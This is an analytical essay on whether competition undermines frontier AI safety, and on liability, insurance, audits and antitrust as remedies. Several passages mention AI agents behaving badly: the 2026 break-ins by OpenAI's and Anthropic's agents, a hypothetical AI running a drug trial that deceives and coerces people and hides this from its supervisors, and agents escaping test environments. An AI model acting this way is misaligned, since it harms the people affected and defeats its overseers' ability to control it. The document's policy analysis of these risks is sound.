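In a 1990 study of 35 large airlines, Rose found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Competition could therefore make some financially struggling airlines less safe even while the industry as a whole became safer.

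### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when competition is intense and the regulator relies too much on the company. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft that used much less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because this would be faster and cheaper.

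The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training was required. The pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS.

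Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push their noses down. After an investigation, a US House committee blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, along with Boeing's technical mistakes and lack of openness. It also blamed the FAA, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash followed less than five months later. The United States then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing redesigned the software. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

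One case can't prove that competition caused the crashes. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo has had no crashes of this kind. A company without rivals might also have chosen the cheaper design, though it would have had less to lose from a delay. But the case shows that the prospect of enormous losses isn't always enough to make a company careful, even in an industry where everyone knows what a crash costs.

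The 737 MAX case also limits what we can conclude from airline deregulation. Safety rules remained in place, but they do little if the regulator lacks the staff or independence to enforce them. The airlines that bought the plane had their own engineers and pilots, and they didn't find the fault either.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The protein study is the most relevant to racing because it compares similar projects that faced different amounts of competition. But we can't use the size of its effect to estimate the risk from AI, because nobody knows how to convert the precision lost in a rushed protein structure into a higher chance of losing control of an AI system.

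Aviation offers the best reason for optimism. AI labs, like airlines, can lose customers over faults they notice, so competition may make AI safer by reducing those faults.

Most of what kept flying safe is missing for catastrophic AI risks. Early in 2026, most risk management at AI companies was voluntary, so there was no equivalent of the FAA's minimum standard. Passengers can avoid a dangerous airline and investigators can learn from each crash, but people could not opt out of an AI catastrophe, and it might leave no survivors to learn from it.

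The AI industry resembles the aircraft industry that produced the 737 MAX. A few companies compete closely, know far more about their products than any outsider, and do much of the safety testing themselves. A government that wanted to regulate AI the way it regulates aviation would need inspectors who can check the labs' work independently, and it would have to recruit them from a small group of experts whom the labs also want to hire.

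The *International AI Safety Report* treats competition as a problem for safety but doesn't quantify its effect. Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that companies have reasons to keep important information secret. They also describe an "evaluation gap": a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how risky it will be in use. This makes it hard to tell even whether AI is becoming less safe. Accident rates were available for the airlines and quality scores for the biologists, but an AI lab could halve its precautions without any obvious change in the figures it publishes.

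Researchers could still look for the effect that Hill and Stein found. They could check whether labs spend less time testing a model when a rival is about to release a similar one, or give safety teams less computing power after losing the lead. The labs presumably have records of both, but outsiders mostly can't see them.

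## Could liability and insurance make firms pay for the risk?

A lab that cuts its precautions saves time and money, while other people bear most of the added danger. The remedy closest to the free market is to make the lab pay for any harm it causes. If a fault has a 10% chance of costing other people $50 million, a lab that must compensate them should be willing to spend up to $5 million to remove it. The lab has this incentive even if no government official knows that the fault exists or how to fix it.

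In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the main way of governing frontier AI should be liability under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. He thinks labs understand their systems better than regulators do, so they will find cheaper ways to reduce the danger once they have to pay for it.

### Negligence and strict liability

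American courts usually make a company pay only if the victim proves negligence, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of his work, Weil explains that this would be hard with AI because the victim would have to name a reasonable precaution, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury.

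Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to uncommon and very dangerous activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants the same rule for AI systems that their developers can't reliably predict or control. Strict liability would give labs a reason to invent new precautions, whereas a negligence rule mostly requires them to follow established ones.

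Some critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. This is a serious objection, because Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2% of the gains from their innovations. Suppose a model would bring society $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. A lab that kept $2 billion of the benefits and paid for all the harm would lose $8 billion, so it wouldn't build the model, and society would miss out on a net benefit of $90 billion. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting labs impose risks for free. That is right in principle, but the subsidy would have to be large unless AI labs keep much more of the value they create than earlier innovators did.

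### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible bill of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

Here is what this means for a lab worth $1 trillion, if each kind of harm has a 1% chance of happening:

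| Harm to others | Loss if it happens | Expected cost | Expected bill for the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large company's systems fail | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| A national disaster | $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| A global disaster | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Human extinction, counting only American lives | $3,400 trillion | $34 trillion | Nothing |

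The last row values 340 million lives at $10 million each, the figure American policymakers use. The lab's expected bill is zero because nobody would be left to sue it.

The lab may be able to pay far less than $1 trillion in damages. Most of a lab's market value comes from expected future profits, which would collapse if the lab caused a disaster. Victims couldn't collect the unpaid damages from its shareholders, who can't lose more than their shares are worth.

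In Shavell's model, a company that spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, a company that cares only about its average profit and whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead, so it takes too little care.

A negligence rule can give the lab a stronger incentive to take precautions here than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution would halve the 1% chance of the $10 trillion disaster, a benefit to society of $50 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the lab's expected bill from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the lab saves $5 billion. Under a negligence rule, a lab that takes the precaution isn't liable at all, so it saves the full $10 billion.

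| Cost of the precaution | Worth it for society? | Strict liability | Negligence rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 billion | Yes | Lab takes it | Lab takes it |
| $8 billion | Yes | Lab skips it | Lab takes it |
| $20 billion | Yes | Lab skips it | Lab skips it |

This advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions a careful lab would have taken, and Weil doubts that it would. Under a negligence rule, a careful lab also pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may go ahead with a project that is too dangerous even when done carefully.

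Shavell considers making other parties liable too, such as a parent company. Several technology companies have invested heavily in the frontier labs and could be made to pay part of the damages. But when a reader of Weil's summary suggested this, Weil replied that it would increase the largest payable harm less than tenfold. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, since an executive with no money left can still go to prison. Neither shared liability nor criminal penalties would work after human extinction.

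### Making labs pay for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, Weil proposes collecting them earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the lab pay for risking the catastrophe as well as for the actual harm.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. The court therefore awards each victim $20 million in punitive damages on top of the compensation.

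These damages cover the full risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, a lab deciding whether to use the system would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. In general, the damages have to be *E*/*q*, where *E* is the expected cost of the catastrophe and *q* is the chance that a near miss happens and leads to a successful lawsuit. If the lab can pay at most *A*, *q* has to be at least *E*/*A*. For the lab that risks a $10 trillion disaster, that is $100 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 10%. If *q* is any lower, damages large enough to deter the lab would bankrupt it, so it would again be judgment-proof.

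Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if labs expect few near misses. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are mildly encouraging because at least some dangerous behaviour appeared early, though the most dangerous kind may not do so.

Labs might also learn to prevent near misses by training their systems to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that lead to lawsuits. This would lower *q* and the labs' expected bills, even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same. Weil would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the large risk. The condition is sensible, but a court would have trouble applying it.

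Estimating the risk would be hard as well. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack under Weil's rule, a jury would have to decide how likely it was that the same agents would cause a disaster, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury would also know more than a regulator deciding in advance, because it would have seen how the system failed.

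American law would have to change too. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Legislation could easily remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it can't override the Constitution.

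### When compulsory insurance backfires

A company that can't pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. For a lab that could pay only $1 trillion of a $10 trillion bill, the share would be nine-tenths. So lawmakers who want such companies to be insured usually have to require it.

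Whether insurance improves safety depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause $1 billion of harm. Suppose better staff training would lower the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| The company's situation | What it saves each year by training its staff |
| --- | --- |
| No insurance | $1 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the training | $5 million |
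| Full insurance, and the insurer can't check | Nothing |

If the insurer can check whether the company did the training, doing it lowers the premium from $10 million to $5 million, which gives the company exactly the right incentive. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the company would skip the training even if it cost only $500,000, which it would have paid without insurance. Economists call this loss of care *moral hazard*.

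Another benefit of compulsory insurance is that the premium makes a company consider whether to start a dangerous project at all. In Shavell's example, the electricity company would build a nuclear plant instead of a coal plant only if the savings exceeded the extra premium. A simpler rule would let only companies with enough assets take part. But Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that either requirement can exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. A small chemical company may be able to pay for the $100,000 of harm it causes each year on average, but not have the $2 million that the worst accident would cost.

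Weil wants labs to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, both for training and for release. A lab that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or its investors to put up enough money instead, wouldn't be allowed to go ahead. He describes this as partly regulation, and it does give up the free market's rule that nobody needs prior permission, though the permission would come from an insurer with its own money at stake.

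Insurers' capital also limits what they can pay. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together had less than $1 trillion in capital in 2025. An insurer that promised to cover a $10 trillion disaster would itself be judgment-proof, so it would have the same reason as the lab to ignore most of the loss. Insurers usually manage large losses by covering many unrelated risks, but a single AI catastrophe could produce claims on all their policies at once.

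### Insurers as private regulators

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists what insurers can do besides set a price. They can inspect clients, refuse to cover those that ignore a safety standard, and make clients pay the first part of any loss. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research.

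He asks when all this outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers have often failed to offset that hazard. Some underpriced their policies to compete for customers, and others encouraged clients to fill in checklists or hide information that could be used against them in court. He thinks an insurer does the most good where other pressures on the client are weak. They are weak for rare catastrophes that would mainly hurt strangers, especially if the client's founders are overconfident or expect a government rescue.

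Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier AI considerably safer but won't do so without government help. He recommends a law that requires the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. He would also bar a lab from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the lab, because the lab would then be checking its own work.

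This version of the market's remedy needs both a legal requirement and a monopoly. Insurers competing for a handful of very large clients may win them by scrutinizing them less, much as competing labs may take less care over safety. A single insurer would avoid that pressure, but if the labs own it, they might all agree to have it scrutinize them less.

The insurance on sale today is very different from this. Since 2018, Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has insured some businesses against AI models that perform worse than promised. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave harm from generative AI out of a business's general liability policy. Catastrophes are even harder to insure, and Trout says that policies typically exclude them.

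### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear power plants to be insured against a catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage companies to build them. Each large plant must now have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every other large reactor have to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides who pays for the rest.

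The second layer gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because it may have to pay for their accidents. Reputation gave companies another reason. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded an institute to inspect and grade one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums for damage to the plants. A similar pool could change how AI labs behave in a race. A lab that knew it would pay for a rival's disaster might want the rival to have more time for testing, and might share what it knew about safety.

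American nuclear power has had a good safety record since then, but we can't tell how much the insurers contributed to it, because the government also regulated the plants strictly. The limit on liability also leaves the largest losses to the public. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at over ¥20 trillion, roughly ten times what the American scheme would pay.

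Weil thinks Price-Anderson is a poor model for AI for this reason. The limit does little harm if regulators already know how to make a plant safe, and he accepts that nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas. But nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants labs or their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes. A government could meet his objection by copying the shared pool without the limit.

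### A tax on computing power

A government could also charge labs in advance, for example through a tax on the computing power they use to train very capable models. This largely avoids the judgment-proof problem. A lab worth $1 trillion couldn't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, but it could pay $100 billion for a 1% chance of one. The tax could even cover the risk of extinction, since the government would collect it before any disaster. If every lab paid the same rate, none would fall behind its rivals by slowing down in response.

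Computing power is a poor measure of danger. Weil compares AI with climate change, where a tax works better than lawsuits. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He thinks lawsuits work better than a tax for AI, because people can often trace a harm to one system but can't easily say how much risk each of a lab's decisions adds.

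Suppose two labs use equal amounts of computing power. One runs a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion disaster and the other a 1% risk. The first should pay $10 billion and the second $100 billion, but a tax on computing power that raised the same total would charge each $55 billion. The careful lab would pay far too much, and neither could lower its bill by being more careful. The government could exempt computing power used for safety research, but labs would then have a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research.

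Setting the rate would be even harder for extinction. At the table's value for American lives, a one-in-a-million risk would cost a lab $3.4 billion, which a large lab could treat as a business expense. A 1% risk would cost $34 trillion, which no lab could pay, so the tax would amount to a ban. Anyone choosing a rate between these would in effect be deciding whether to allow the research.

### Private regulators with a public licence

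In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another use of markets, which they called "regulatory markets". The government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private companies as regulators to meet them. Each AI developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find the cheapest and least intrusive way to meet the targets, and one that misses them can lose its licence.

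Letting developers choose among private regulators would bring more expertise and experimentation into regulation than a government agency might manage. But developers would have reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many risky mortgage investments while the banks selling those investments paid their fees. The government can prevent this only if it can tell when a regulator is doing a bad job. It can do so for common accidents, which inspectors can count. But if a private regulator let the risk of catastrophe rise from 0.1% to 1% a year, there would probably still be no catastrophe on its record after a decade.

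California took a small step in this direction on 9 September 2026, when its governor signed two laws on checking AI systems. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for choosing "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. A lab may pay for its own assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result.

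SB 813 doesn't create a regulatory market, because no developer has to hire one of these organisations or have an audit. A developer also isn't liable simply because it failed to meet one of the standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court must treat an audit that followed the standards as relevant but not decisive. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission with basic and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that another version might have protected certified developers from lawsuits.

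The second law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone selling audits of whether an AI system's controls meet state law must first join a public register. Registered auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Someone who had an important role in what the audit covers can't work on the audit for a year after leaving the company. The report must describe any important evidence the auditor couldn't get, but it goes to the company rather than the public. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law doesn't.

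Independence may be hard to achieve even with these rules. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Few outside groups could afford that work without help from the company they were investigating.

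The two laws could still matter for insurance. Compulsory cover backfires when insurers can't see what their clients do, and good auditors would let them see more. Insurers could also refuse to cover unaudited labs, which would make California's voluntary audits nearly compulsory for any lab that needed insurance.

### Which harms can a price cover?

Liability works well for harms that a court can trace to a lab and that the lab can afford to pay for, such as a break-in by its AI agents or dangerous medical advice from its model. Strict liability would probably work better than negligence for these harms, because victims can rarely see what precautions a lab took. Insurance and shared pools could extend liability to disasters costing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, as long as insurers can inspect the labs. For larger disasters, damages for near misses would help where there is usually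 a warning first. For extinction, labs could only be charged in advance, and nobody knows the risk well enough to set the charge.

Some harms fall outside liability for legal rather than financial reasons. Weil accepts that liability can't deal with most political disinformation, or easily reach a lab in a country whose courts won't enforce an American judgment. Liability also misses some of the harm caused when labs race each other. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it and get closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by rushing out something dangerous. OpenAI might have to pay for the damage, but no court would make Meta pay for putting OpenAI under pressure.

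In the main scenario of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is still roughly 33% when each lab takes into account all the risk its research creates for the industry, as an ideal liability rule would require, compared with 6% under a common rule. Making labs pay for harm to everyone else as well should lower the 33%, but they would still be racing for the prize.

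## Can competitors agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

A shared limit on how fast labs develop AI would weaken the race between them, which liability does not stop. But if the labs agreed on the limit among themselves, they might break competition (antitrust) law. Companies form a *cartel* when they agree not to compete, usually by selling less or charging more, and an agreement to improve AI more slowly looks a lot like one.

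The two grocers who want Sundays off could break competition law by agreeing to close. In the 1970s, competing car dealers around Detroit agreed to close on Saturdays and some evenings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law together with the Justice Department, ruled in 1989 that this was illegal, because opening hours are part of what a dealer offers its customers. If Michigan had passed a law closing every dealer at those times, the dealers could have had the same time off legally.

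### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be for use if one ever became necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text, in which the signatories say that competition discourages any company or country from holding back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

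A letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate it with each other, and outsiders would verify it. Such an agreement is close to what competition law is meant to prevent, though the letter also called for government action.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

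1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the lab follows its own safety rules, and they report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He said the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that he suggested waivers from antitrust law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) says such a waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

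Amodei would prefer a law regulating every American frontier lab. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls this the most effective method because it also covers labs that won't cooperate. But he thinks laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily.

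On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers that each company sets up: controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't mention how fast labs develop AI, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

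On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, citing Politico, describes the speed limit as a period of 60 to 90 days in which advanced models couldn't improve their own abilities autonomously. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

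| Proposal | Outside checks on safety | Limit on speed | Whom it would bind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, July | Better oversight, in general terms | Only the means to impose one | Nobody yet |
| Letter on the Assembly's site, September | Yes | Yes | Labs that join |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators, September | Yes | No | Anthropic, then other labs if governments require it |
| Amodei's coordination among democracies, September | Common standards | Yes | Frontier labs in those countries |
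| White House Accord, September | Yes | No | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Amodei's principles for a law, November | Yes | Yes | Every lab the law covers |

### Why audits alone don't slow the race

Anthropic has already slowed down on its own, delaying its next model by at least six weeks to add security measures, according to Digi24. In Gan's main scenario, such restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two have one fewer serious rival and cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%. Binding all three labs would lower it to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of that reduction.

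Audits also leave the incentive to race in place, because a lab that passes every audit still gains just as much from reaching the next model first. Suppose audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. In Gan's model, the labs would respond by putting 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. Under a common rule, with the same safety research, the risk would be about 4%. These numbers depend on the scenario's assumptions, and Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their job.

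However, a speed limit would probably fail without audits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't quickly detect cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests and covered only those in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles because satellites could count them. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

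Evaluators embedded in a lab could check how much computing power goes to each project and whether the lab is hiding a training run. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. The Accord could therefore help a later speed limit work even if it has no effect on speed now.

### What American law forbids

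The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal without asking whether they do any good. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*. Whoever challenges the agreement must first show that it harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, as an agreement on a standard plug does by letting people buy appliances from any maker. Even then, the challenger can win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

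If three labs shared reports on how their agents escaped from test environments, a court would probably use the rule of reason and find little to object to. But if the same labs agreed that none of them would train a larger model before July, they would be limiting their output, and their main defence would be that this makes the world safer, which isn't a benefit to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

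The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that the lowest bidder would cut corners, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The Court replied that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. So many products can injure people, from cars to medicines, that an exception for dangerous ones would in effect repeal antitrust law.

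The Court's reasoning applies better to bridges than to AI catastrophes. The Court assumed that buyers who can choose freely get safer products as well as cheaper ones. A city that orders a bridge cares whether it falls down and can hire an expert to check the design. But customers choosing an AI model can't judge the risk of catastrophe, and most of the people exposed to it aren't customers. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a lower court would still have to follow the 1978 decision.

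The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of some joint work. It requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, and it lowers the damages if the members have told the government about the venture. Someone who wins a private antitrust case normally receives three times their loss. If companies proved that an agreement among labs had cost them $10 billion, the labs would normally owe $30 billion, but they would owe $10 billion plus costs if they had registered the venture.

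Labs could use this statute to run a shared safety laboratory. It would be much less useful for a slowdown, because it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project. A slowdown agreement would have to restrict each lab's own capability research. Holland & Knight also concludes that the protection is partial and that labs may need new legislation.

A waiver could require officials to supervise the labs' meetings. In 2020 the US government used a defence production law to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate under official supervision during the pandemic. Congress could also impose the limit itself, and companies wouldn't be forming a cartel by obeying a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks legislation could become more likely when Democrats take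 control of both houses of Congress in January, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### What officials said

Antitrust officials from both parties responded to Amodei within about ten days, and none of the four quoted most often wanted an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing law covers dangerous and untested products and has no exception for AI.

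Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety, and he offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that they don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

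Kanter is probably right about faults that hurt a lab's own customers, since each lab has its own reasons to fix them. But the racing models are about a danger that one careful lab can't remove. His answer also leaves unclear whether slowing down together would count as legitimate safety work.

Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC assured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks. The statement covers technical details such as the signature of a new virus, but not prices, output or business plans. According to Mondaq's analysis, it is a good model for labs that want to warn each other about dangerous behaviour. It is less useful for agreements about spending on training or release dates, which are much closer to the decisions companies normally make in competition with each other.

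In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether competing AI firms that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn, but it had probably not issued any by 17 November, because the experts were still asking for it that day.

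Some had reasons beyond the usual dislike of exceptions. One expert wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that their incentives don't keep people safe. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. A third cited the engineers' case and doubted that antitrust agencies should weigh safety against competition. The agencies have no expertise in safety, this expert argued, and other industries would soon ask them to weigh other social goals.

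Even favourable guidance would give the labs limited protection. They would know what federal officials intend to prosecute, and a court might find the guidance persuasive, but private companies could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress would be safer for the labs, but harder to withdraw if they misused it.

### Do the leading labs want protection from rivals?

Many critics think safety is a pretext. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure talks about safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest labs.

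*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, argues that Anthropic would gain from what economists call *raising rivals' costs*. Anthropic has chosen to let in outside evaluators, so it would have an advantage if the state made its competitors do the same. Companies spent $5.3 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, and the article doubts that they were paying for fewer rules, since it thinks they usually want rules that suit them.

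Il Foglio also mentions the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell more of their own. According to Il Foglio, in AI the same people make the moral case for restrictions and stand to profit from them.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares open models to generic drugs, and safety rules to an approval process that established companies have made so expensive that nobody can sell generics.

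A cartel and a plan to raise rivals' costs harm different groups, though critics often treat them as the same thing. When members of a cartel charge more or improve their products more slowly, customers lose, but competitors outside the cartel usually benefit because they can win customers more easily. A plan to raise rivals' costs hurts those competitors directly. If small AI companies oppose a pacing agreement, that suggests they expect to have to follow expensive rules, not that they expect the large labs to raise prices.

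A speed limit that applies only at the frontier could even help newcomers. Suppose the leading labs advance by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as they have recently, and a newcomer starts seven points behind and advances at the same speed. The newcomer would never catch up at that rate, but it would catch up in a year if a limit halved the leaders' speed.

The cost of audits could put smaller labs at a disadvantage. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The largest labs can easily afford $200 million a year, but Thinking Machines Lab would have to spend a tenth of its first large funding round every year to buy the same service. A law could avoid this by scaling audits to the size of the lab or exempting companies far from the frontier.

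The labs reply that they have made sacrifices themselves. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought was right, and that it has begun working with embedded evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) accepts that the commitment to evaluators is credible, because it costs money and exposes the company's secrets. But it points out that Amodei's other two steps would also bind competitors, and it asks whether better security and full liability for negligence wouldn't deal with an incident like the Hugging Face attack more directly.

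In September, Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This explains why the labs might accept a limit and why critics distrust it. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

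We can learn little about the labs' motives from their request for a common limit, because a lab that feared a catastrophe and a lab that wanted less competition would both ask for one. To tell them apart, we would have to look at the terms of the agreement and what happened afterwards.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

| Evidence | What a safety agreement would look like | What a cartel would look like |
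| --- | --- | --- |
| What the labs limit | Training of more capable models | Prices, sales or improvements to existing products |
| Safety research | Free of limits, with results shared | Also limited, so that nobody has to spend more |
| Profit margins on existing models | No higher than before | Higher |
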